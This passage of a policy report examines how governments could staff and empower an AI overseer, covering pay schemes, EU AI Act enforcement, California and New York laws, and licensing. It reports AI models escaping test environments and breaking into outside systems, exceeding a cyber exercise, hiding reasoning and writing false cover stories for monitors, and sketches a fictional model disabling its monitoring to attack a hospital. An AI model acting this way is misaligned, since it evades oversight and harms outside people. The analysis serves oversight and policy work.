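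The programme attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. Hiring was much slower. By May 2026 the Tech Force had made up to 200 hires, of whom ten had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November, half the original goal, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is about one engineer for every 70 people who had expressed interest. Not all of them would have been qualified, but the main delay came after they had expressed interest.

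Officials gave several reasons for it. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, told Nextgov/FCW that agency personnel offices were confused about which rules applied and unused to hiring from a central list. The Energy Department's chief information officer said that recruits took a long time to bring on board even after they were selected, FedScoop reported. Another official, Pete Waterman, blamed the preference that federal law gives veterans, and the government temporarily placed him on leave after the comment.

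Even at half its target, the Tech Force is large by federal standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* compares it with the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge, which hired about 250 people in a year. But a software engineer who can modernise a benefits system may know little about testing a frontier model. One person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the experience usual at their grade, and wondered how colleagues would react to the applicants' pay. The Tech Force could supply an overseer with capable engineers, but they would need experienced researchers to direct them.

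Two years is also short for work that involves comparing successive models. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for technology fellows to stay. The older US Digital Corps already treats its fellowships as a route to permanent posts. Its fellows in Washington start at $86,000. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) covers its July graduation, but as of May the corps had taken in no new class since Trump returned to office. A programme that develops its own specialists needs a new intake every year, even when its political sponsors have lost interest.

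The America First Policy Institute proposes adding a Tech Force Reserve, whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. This could suit a university researcher with a rare skill, but employees of frontier developers would have an almost permanent conflict of interest.

### Separate pay systems

Congress has also let some agencies leave the General Schedule, and the bank regulators are the main example. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, hundreds of lenders failed, and supervisors struggled to keep experienced examiners. The Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 let the main federal bank regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), set their own pay. The act also required them to consult one another and seek comparable pay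 and benefits, which discourages them from bidding for each other's staff.

They therefore compare their pay with that of other regulators, not Wall Street. Some senior employees earn more than a cabinet secretary, though still much less than a successful banker. The regulators can also fund these salaries more easily than most agencies. The Comptroller's office collects fees from banks and the FDIC collects insurance premiums, so neither has to wait for an annual vote in Congress to raise pay.

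The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000 and joined the group of better-paid agencies in 2002. Turnover then fell, but the dot-com crash had also made private jobs scarcer, so higher pay does not explain the whole drop. Unlike the Comptroller's office, the SEC needs Congress to approve its budget each year, so its legal right to pay more helps only if Congress provides the money.

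The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, gave the NRC a narrower exemption. The commission's chair can directly appoint exceptionally well-qualified people, some for fixed terms, after certifying a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. The chair can also set pay outside the General Schedule, within a legal ceiling, after certifying that ordinary pay is too low to attract or keep the staff the commission needs. The act also provides for hiring and performance bonuses. The NRC still publishes an ordinary pay table that ends at $197,200, so the new powers supplement the old system.

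The NRC's approach would be easier to pass for an AI agency, because Congress would not have to create a new pay scale. But it gives the chair more discretion, and a chair who wanted a weak agency could decline to certify a need. Such a chair would find it harder to neglect a pay system like the bank regulators'.

Either approach would cost little for an overseer of the size now under discussion. Paying 50 senior specialists $400,000 each, instead of the $195,200 in IFP's model, would add about $10 million a year, or 12% of IFP's $84 million budget. Those specialists would then earn roughly what FAS says a new PhD receives in industry. AI companies could still offer more, but specialists would give up much less pay by taking the government job.

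### How Britain recruited

UK AISI stayed inside the civil service and got around its salary limits by adding a "technical allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At the lowest of the five levels in the September advertisement, the base is £39,850 and the allowance brings the total to between £65,000 and £75,000. At the highest, the base is £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles it. The government also pays 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, into the employee's pension.

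These salaries are good for a researcher choosing between British universities, public institutes and government, though a frontier developer would pay several times more. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its security research group at £45,505 to £51,465. UK AISI's lowest salary is at least a quarter higher than that.

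The AI Security Institute says its technical staff include senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Geoffrey Irving, whom it hired as a research director, had worked at OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. Hiring such people early makes later hiring easier, because strong researchers want to work with colleagues they respect and because it takes experts to judge applicants. Candidates for the misuse team, which attacks models' safeguards to find weaknesses, have a research interview and a technical assessment as well as conversations with managers.

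The institute attributes its success to a structure that lets it "operate like a startup". Its job advertisement offers direct lines to the prime minister's office, early access to models, time to pursue risky research ideas and opportunities to publish. These are recruiting claims, but candidates can easily check some of them, since the institute does publish research and test unreleased models.

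The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so it can recruit, but it could still be replacing many of them every year. Frequent departures would hurt an overseer more than most research groups, because a tester who has examined one company's models for three years knows where earlier problems were and which explanations turned out to be wrong.

### Can mission and access replace pay?

UK AISI is good evidence that some specialists will accept much less money for public work. FAS reports that industry researchers have similarly sought university posts at drastically lower salaries to gain more freedom. Some of these people may already have made enough money at a company to afford the change. They are also the most likely to hold shares in that company, so an overseer needs workable rules on selling stock as much as it needs an inspiring mission.

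Mission alone is not enough to attract these experts, since the British government needs to supplement a civil service salary by as much as £70,395. A staff list also doesn't show which candidates declined. Those candidates may be concentrated in the skills that companies value most, such as training very large models, so a team of 100 could look well staffed while having nobody who has recently trained one.

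CAISI offers many of the same attractions, and its recruitment page also describes "a startup within government", with offices in San Francisco and Washington and close links to the intelligence agencies. It has far less money than UK AISI, so comparing their staff numbers would show little about how well a mission attracts staff. But someone who joins to do influential, published research has reason to look elsewhere when the centre stops publishing and loses two directors in a year. A government can probably recruit good people for much less than industry pays if it gives them useful work, adequate computing and some confidence that the job will last. The US government has made the lower pay harder to accept by offering less of all three.

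### Do AI tools reduce the number of experts needed?

AI systems can already do part of a tester's job, including writing test software, trying thousands of attacks on a safeguard and scoring the answers. UK AISI's misuse team lists automated attack methods among its main projects. IFP notes that a set of tests can run for years before it needs a major update, which would free some of the people who built it.

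In IFP's equipped CAISI, about 109 of the 184 staff would develop tests, run them or monitor the field. If AI tools did half of that work, the centre would need about 55 fewer people and, at IFP's rates, $25 million less a year. This is only an illustration, and some of the savings would have to be spent on computing.

Testers still cannot hand every task to AI tools. They have to decide which dangers to look for and whether a surprising result comes from the model or from a broken test. They also have to check the automated scoring, which CAISI lists as a separate research problem. This checking matters more when the tool comes from a company under examination, because a model used to grade its developer's next model could share the new model's blind spots. The same tools also help developers produce more models and more complex agents, so the overseer has more to test.

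AI tools are therefore more likely to reduce an overseer's need for junior engineers than for senior researchers. A smaller team would cost less in wages, but it would depend more on the people who are hardest to hire at a salary of $197,200.

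## What legal powers does an AI overseer need?

Even an overseer with good researchers needs legal authority to examine a model when the developer does not want to cooperate. The EU AI Act is the fullest current example of such authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, working mainly through the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's.

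Amendments passed in 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). They did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 are exempt from enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

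### Demanding documents and testing models

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to judge whether they are complying. Each request sets a deadline and states the fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Officials cannot penalise a developer for leaving something out of documents it hands over voluntarily.

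Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the EU AI Office's legal powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and then sent formal requests.

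When a regulator compels a company to answer questions, it still gets only the company's own account. Article 92 of the EU AI Act therefore lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the office a reasoned alert about a model.

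The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the servers it runs on, as well as any level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logs that would record their queries, which makes it easier to keep tests secret when they run on the company's servers.

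CAISI and UK AISI have no such rights. Even Article 92 does not provide for routine checks of every new model, because the office needs one of the two reasons above and must first consult a board of national representatives. Access to weights also carries a risk, since a thief could steal any extra copy. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols, and officials could reduce the risk further by testing on the developer's machines whenever secrecy allows.

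### Entering offices and questioning staff

The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not let officials enter a developer's offices or compel its employees to give interviews. The Commission has stronger powers in competition cases, where it can arrive unannounced, copy records and ask staff to explain them. The Digital Services Act gives it similar powers over the largest online platforms.

An unannounced visit makes it harder for a company to tidy its files, and an interview can reveal things that nobody wrote down. An engineer might remember that a colleague warned about a faulty safeguard, or that managers shortened testing to meet a launch date. For AI, the right to interview staff is probably more useful than the right to enter buildings, because most of the physical evidence is on servers that officials can demand to see remotely. European officials would also struggle to use a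 right of entry against companies based in San Francisco. American inspectors usually need consent or a warrant to enter, though legislatures can authorise visits without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

When cooperation is voluntary, a company decides whether officials hear about an accident. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that have signed it, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Officials who receive reports from several companies can also notice patterns that no single company could see.

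The main legal gap concerns accidents during development. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face break-in probably fell outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, so OpenAI had duties to secure it and report serious incidents.

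The exemption is easier to defend for an early experiment than for a released model that a company is testing. But developers often run their most demanding tests on unreleased models, so the exemption may exclude the accidents that officials most need to know about. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but another company could read the law differently.

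Whistleblowers can tell officials about incidents that a company has not reported, or has reported without the worst details. The AI Office has opened a secure reporting tool for people who work with developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU's whistleblower directive bars employers from punishing staff who report breaches of the AI Act.

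California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against whistleblowers, but protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this narrow definition to late amendments. An engineer who maintains servers and notices a model copying itself would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. The engineer may not know whether the company broke any law, so an overseer would learn more if SB 53 protected anyone who reports a serious danger in good faith.

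### Ordering changes, halting and recalling

An official who finds a danger in a voluntary test can only recommend a fix. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although the article uses the word "request", a developer that refuses can face a fine. The AI Office can hold talks with the developer first, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes in them legally binding. This is quicker than a contested order and suits a company that accepts it has a problem.

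The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster in emergencies. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the Act. A company might challenge such an order in court, because Articles 90 to 93 do not mention interim measures and the Commission created them in a procedural regulation.

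These powers have practical limits. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model from every computer that has downloaded it. The Act also contains no express power to stop a training run. If developers needed an overseer's permission before release, the overseer could act before customers depended on a model. A regulator with only recall powers must disrupt a product already in use. Officials will probably order few recalls for that reason, so the less drastic powers to restrict access and require repairs may matter more.

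### Fines

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, denying access for an evaluation or refusing to carry out a measure under Article 93.

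Fines can discourage future breaches, but they take too long to contain a model that is already dangerous. Before fining a company, the European Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

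The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

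The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about the summer's break-ins. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk describes, campaigners and researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' answers independently.

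By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent them only requests for information. It has therefore quickly used its mildest power, while its powers to test and withdraw models remain unproven. A formal case would also force the Commission to defend its view of the research exemption. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the break-ins could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

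### California and New York

The American state laws rely mostly on publication and reporting. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with an Illinois law that will also require independent audits. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's law, but important differences remain.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
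|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main group covered | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and lighter duties for smaller ones | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | A safety framework and a transparency report on each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
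| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General |

A safety framework describes how a developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, which used to be a voluntary promise. The developer still writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

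The penalties are small for such large companies. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just at the $500 million threshold and less for larger ones, compared with the EU's 3%. Neither state law lets an official enter a developer's offices, demand access to a model or order its withdrawal. A tougher California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their models and be able to shut them down, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that earlier bill in 2024.

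There is a reasonable argument for starting with fewer powers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without freezing a valuable technology. But the law can provide evidence only about the events it covers, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that it did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. In AGORA's copy of the law, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

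OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). The next month, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### What US federal agencies could already do

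No federal statute gives an agency general authority over frontier models, but several older laws give the government some relevant powers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. In 2023 President Biden used it to order companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Another president could issue a similar order without new legislation while the act is in force, but most of the act expires unless Congress renews it.

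The act is less useful for stopping a company. Its best-known power lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which could give testers priority access to computing power. It also lets the president allocate scarce materials and services. An administration might try to use this to divert computing power from a training run, but that would be a novel use of the act, and companies would probably sue. Refusing to supply information carries a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison seriously.

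Export controls can stop some activities outright. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did for Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would drop the rule.

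Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Strict controls on model weights could therefore disrupt work at any laboratory that employs foreign researchers. But export controls do not stop an American company from selling a dangerous model to Americans. They also generally exempt published weights and other technology that anyone can freely obtain, and letting a foreign customer query a model on an American server does not normally count as exporting it.

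The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law, as it did in 2024 to study partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies. It can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. Its 2021 settlement with the photo app Everalbum required the company to delete models built on improperly obtained data. But a developer that honestly describes a dangerous model is not deceiving anyone, so the commission would have to show that the model causes or is likely to cause substantial harm to consumers.

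After a computer break-in, the FBI could obtain a search warrant and seize records. But the federal computer crime law punishes people who intentionally gain access without permission, so prosecutors would struggle if a model acted in a way no employee intended. Federal agencies could learn a good deal under existing law, but none has clear authority to withdraw a model from the American market simply because it is too dangerous.

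### One incident under three laws

Suppose that Alder, a fictional San Francisco developer with $2 billion in annual revenue, sells a model in California, New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, its staff discover that a copy of the model, working on an internal project, has switched off its monitoring, reached the internet and locked the records of a hospital in Lyon. One patient was seriously injured because an operation was delayed. Alder has stopped the copy, and the hospital is working normally again.

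| Law | Whom Alder must tell | Deadline | Who could order withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, French authorities | Without undue delay, and by 6 March if Alder has signed the Code of Practice | European Commission, for the EU market |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Nobody under this act |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Nobody under this act |

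Because someone was injured, the incident meets California's definition, which includes a loss of control that causes bodily harm. New York's similar act should treat it the same way. If the copy were still active in the hospital's network and threatening patients' lives, California would require Alder to warn the police or another public safety agency by 9 a.m. on 2 March. If nobody had been hurt, Alder might argue that it didn't have to report the incident to California, unless the way its model evaded monitoring showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

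If Alder hid the incident, California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing report, while the EU could fine the company up to $60 million. The Commission could also order interim measures while it investigated. Alder would have a weak defence if it claimed the copy was part of exempt research, because the same model was already on sale in Europe.

A withdrawal order would take the model away from Alder's European customers, but it would not necessarily stop Alder from running the model internally in San Francisco, where the attack began. California's attorney general could ask a court to stop the internal use under the state's general law on unfair business practices, although the attorney general would first have to persuade a judge that Alder had broken that law.

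## How would a licence for AI work, step by step?

In the Lyon example, every deadline started after Alder's model had locked the hospital's records. A licensing authority would examine a model before it could do such damage. How early it would do so depends on which of a developer's activities require permission by law.

### What could need a licence

A legislature could attach the licence to the chips used to train a model, the company that builds it, the training run, the company's internal use of the finished model, or the model's release to customers.

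| What needs a licence | When officials can step in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers of AI chips | Before training | The same chips serve harmless projects |
| The developer | Before the company starts, then at each renewal | One approval covers many different models |
| A training run | Before the model exists | Officials can judge only a plan |
| Internal deployment | After training, before staff rely on the model | The line between testing a model and using it is blurred |
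| Release | Before customers get the model | A model that the company keeps for itself escapes review |

Chips are the easiest of these to count, because a large training run needs thousands of them in data centres that use a lot of electricity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could carry out very large training runs only with a cryptographic licence, a digital code that an authority would issue to developers that had passed an audit. The code could expire, so officials could end a developer's permission by not renewing it. Chips already in data centres lack this feature, so the method would take years to cover most training.

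A licence for the developer resembles a bank's charter. Officials would judge whether the company can protect its models from theft and whether its managers act on safety warnings, but they would learn little about the next model. A licence to release a model lets them test the finished model, but the company's staff may have used it for months by then.

### Which models would need one

A law also needs a threshold for when it applies, so that a student's project does not require the same paperwork as a frontier model. The main candidates are training compute, measured capability and company revenue.

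Compute is the only one of these that describes the model and that a developer can estimate before training. Suppose Alder plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

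6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³) = 8.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's 10²⁶. Alder then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Suppose the model produces 10 trillion tokens of attempts and Alder trains it on all of them. Producing each token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six more, which adds 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 1.16 × 10²⁶, so Alder crosses California's threshold only in the second stage.

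Officials could check this figure against Alder's hardware. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 50,000 chips would need about 67 days. If records showed the chips running at full load for 150 days, the authority could ask what else Alder had trained.

Measured capability is closer to what the law is meant to control. Axios (2023) reported that Microsoft wanted licensing to depend on a product's capability or specific risks. Ben Brooks of Stability AI replied that regulators first had to know exactly what they were measuring. Measuring capability remains difficult. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.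 If a law required a licence above 24 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model needed one.

The American pre-release review uses a classified test of cyber skills as its capability trigger. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It suggests that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the threshold, but also harder for an honest developer to know in advance whether the rules apply.

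A revenue threshold is easy to check and exempts start-ups, but a company with rich investors and no customers could still build a dangerous model. Revenue is therefore a better basis for reducing small firms' paperwork than for deciding who needs a licence. A legislature could use the amount of compute to decide who must notify the authority, then use capability tests to decide which models need a full review.

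### One application from start to finish

Suppose Congress creates an authority that must approve each frontier model before release. Alder estimates that training its next model will take more compute than the threshold, so it notifies the authority before training begins. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with such notices. As models became more dangerous, the government could require a safety case before a large training run and eventually make developers wait for permission, as it does for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

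When training ends, Alder submits a description of the model, its own test results, its security arrangements and a list of past incidents. Officials check that the file is complete, and the legal time limit for a decision runs from that day. Without a rule on what counts as a complete file, an agency could delay its decision indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more documents.

The core of the file is the safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which METR reviewed, is an early example. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a fuller one. Its argument about misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment.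 The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. A reviewer would test each claim and ask whether one mistake, such as overrating the monitoring system, would undermine several of them.

The authority then runs its own tests. As an example of current practice, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release and could read the model's written reasoning. METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, which METR then approved. An authority could improve on this by choosing how long to test and writing its own findings.

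Officials now approve the model, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Congress would have to tell them how safe a model must be. ARI, an advocacy group, complains that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate to the risk. In this case the authority lets Alder release the model to the public with its hacking abilities blocked, and offer the full version to security companies that officials have vetted. Alder must also monitor all use of the model and report any serious incident within three days.

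Somebody has to check that Alder keeps to these conditions. Anthropic introduced filters in May 2025 to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons, but until April 2026 it did not apply them to traffic from platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that described the filters accurately could still mislead an official who didn't ask which traffic they covered.

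Alder's licence lasts two years. If Alder gives the model new tools or retrains it substantially, it must apply for an amendment, because either change could create abilities that the authority never tested. If Alder breaks a condition, the authority normally gives it notice and a chance to respond before revoking the licence. In an emergency, officials can suspend the licence first and hold the hearing afterwards.

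Alder can appeal to a court, which would usually check whether the authority followed the law and had reasonable grounds, without repeating the tests. In the United States, it could also argue that the whole scheme violates free speech. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that requiring approval for open release, or for access through a developer's servers, would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required such a system to decide quickly, provide prompt review by a judge and put the burden of proof on the censor. If judges applied those rules to AI, licensing would lose one of its main advantages, because the burden of proof would move back to the authority.

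### Designs that researchers have proposed

The best-known early design came from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, whose 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance. Licensing was one option for enforcement, alongside a supervisor with power to punish violations. Developers would need a licence to deploy a frontier model and "potentially" to develop one. They suggested compute as a first way to identify the models covered, and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

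They also wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have abilities that severely threatened public safety. Claude Mythos has since made that judgement out of date for cyberattacks. Their order of steps still makes sense, because an authority without agreed standards would have little basis for refusing anyone a licence.

A stricter design, modelled on drug approval, would require a company to complete experiments that meet an official standard before it may sell a product. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his work on the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a stable product with a known maker, whereas several companies may alter a model after its release. Officials also know little about which harms to test for, and the harm can spread far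 beyond the user. Carpenter and Ezell recommended learning from lighter forms of regulation while testing methods improved. Mark and Scher discuss a broader system that would also draw on aviation and nuclear regulation and require a safety case before development began.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, analyses the widest proposal, under which the US government would license the hardware for frontier AI, the creation of models and their dissemination. Each licence would cover a gap in the others. For example, a creation licence would cover models that a company never sells, and hardware records would help officials find developers that had not applied for a licence.

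Bullock and colleagues conclude that existing law cannot support the full scheme. The closest substitute would be to use the Defense Production Act to allocate chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, but no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. With the president's approval, companies can also make voluntary agreements under the act that protect them from antitrust suits. Developers could use one to agree on safety standards or on a slower pace for larger training runs.

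### Can a licensing authority tell safe models from dangerous ones?

All these designs assume that an expert who examines a model can judge it reliably. METR's recent work is the best available evidence on this. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as "low", up from "very low" in February. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version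 made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A licensing authority would have more access and would not need the company's consent to publish.

More access does not remove all the uncertainty, however. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR received extensive non-public data for a separate study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence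 had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. An authority could read such evidence but might be unable to publish it, so outsiders would have to take many of its decisions on trust.

Some of the most useful evidence also arrives too late for a release decision. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument relied on a weak staff survey and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because nobody had publicly reported after the model's release that it had automated research in an important field. An authority deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

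A model may also behave well in most tests and badly in a few. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which it no longer does in such tests. An authority's own laboratory would need similar precautions.

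A fault that appears in nine of 43 runs is fairly easy to find, since ten runs would miss it only about 10% of the time. Rare faults are much harder to find. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests will miss the problem about 90% of the time, but customers who gave the model a million tasks a day would see it about 100 times a day.

This arithmetic assumes that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use. But models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this may be more common than it believes. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for monitors. If so, testers who read a model's reasoning, as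 METR did with Mythos 5.1, would have to treat it as doubtful evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing and verification is premature because there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Developers publish alignment scores, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

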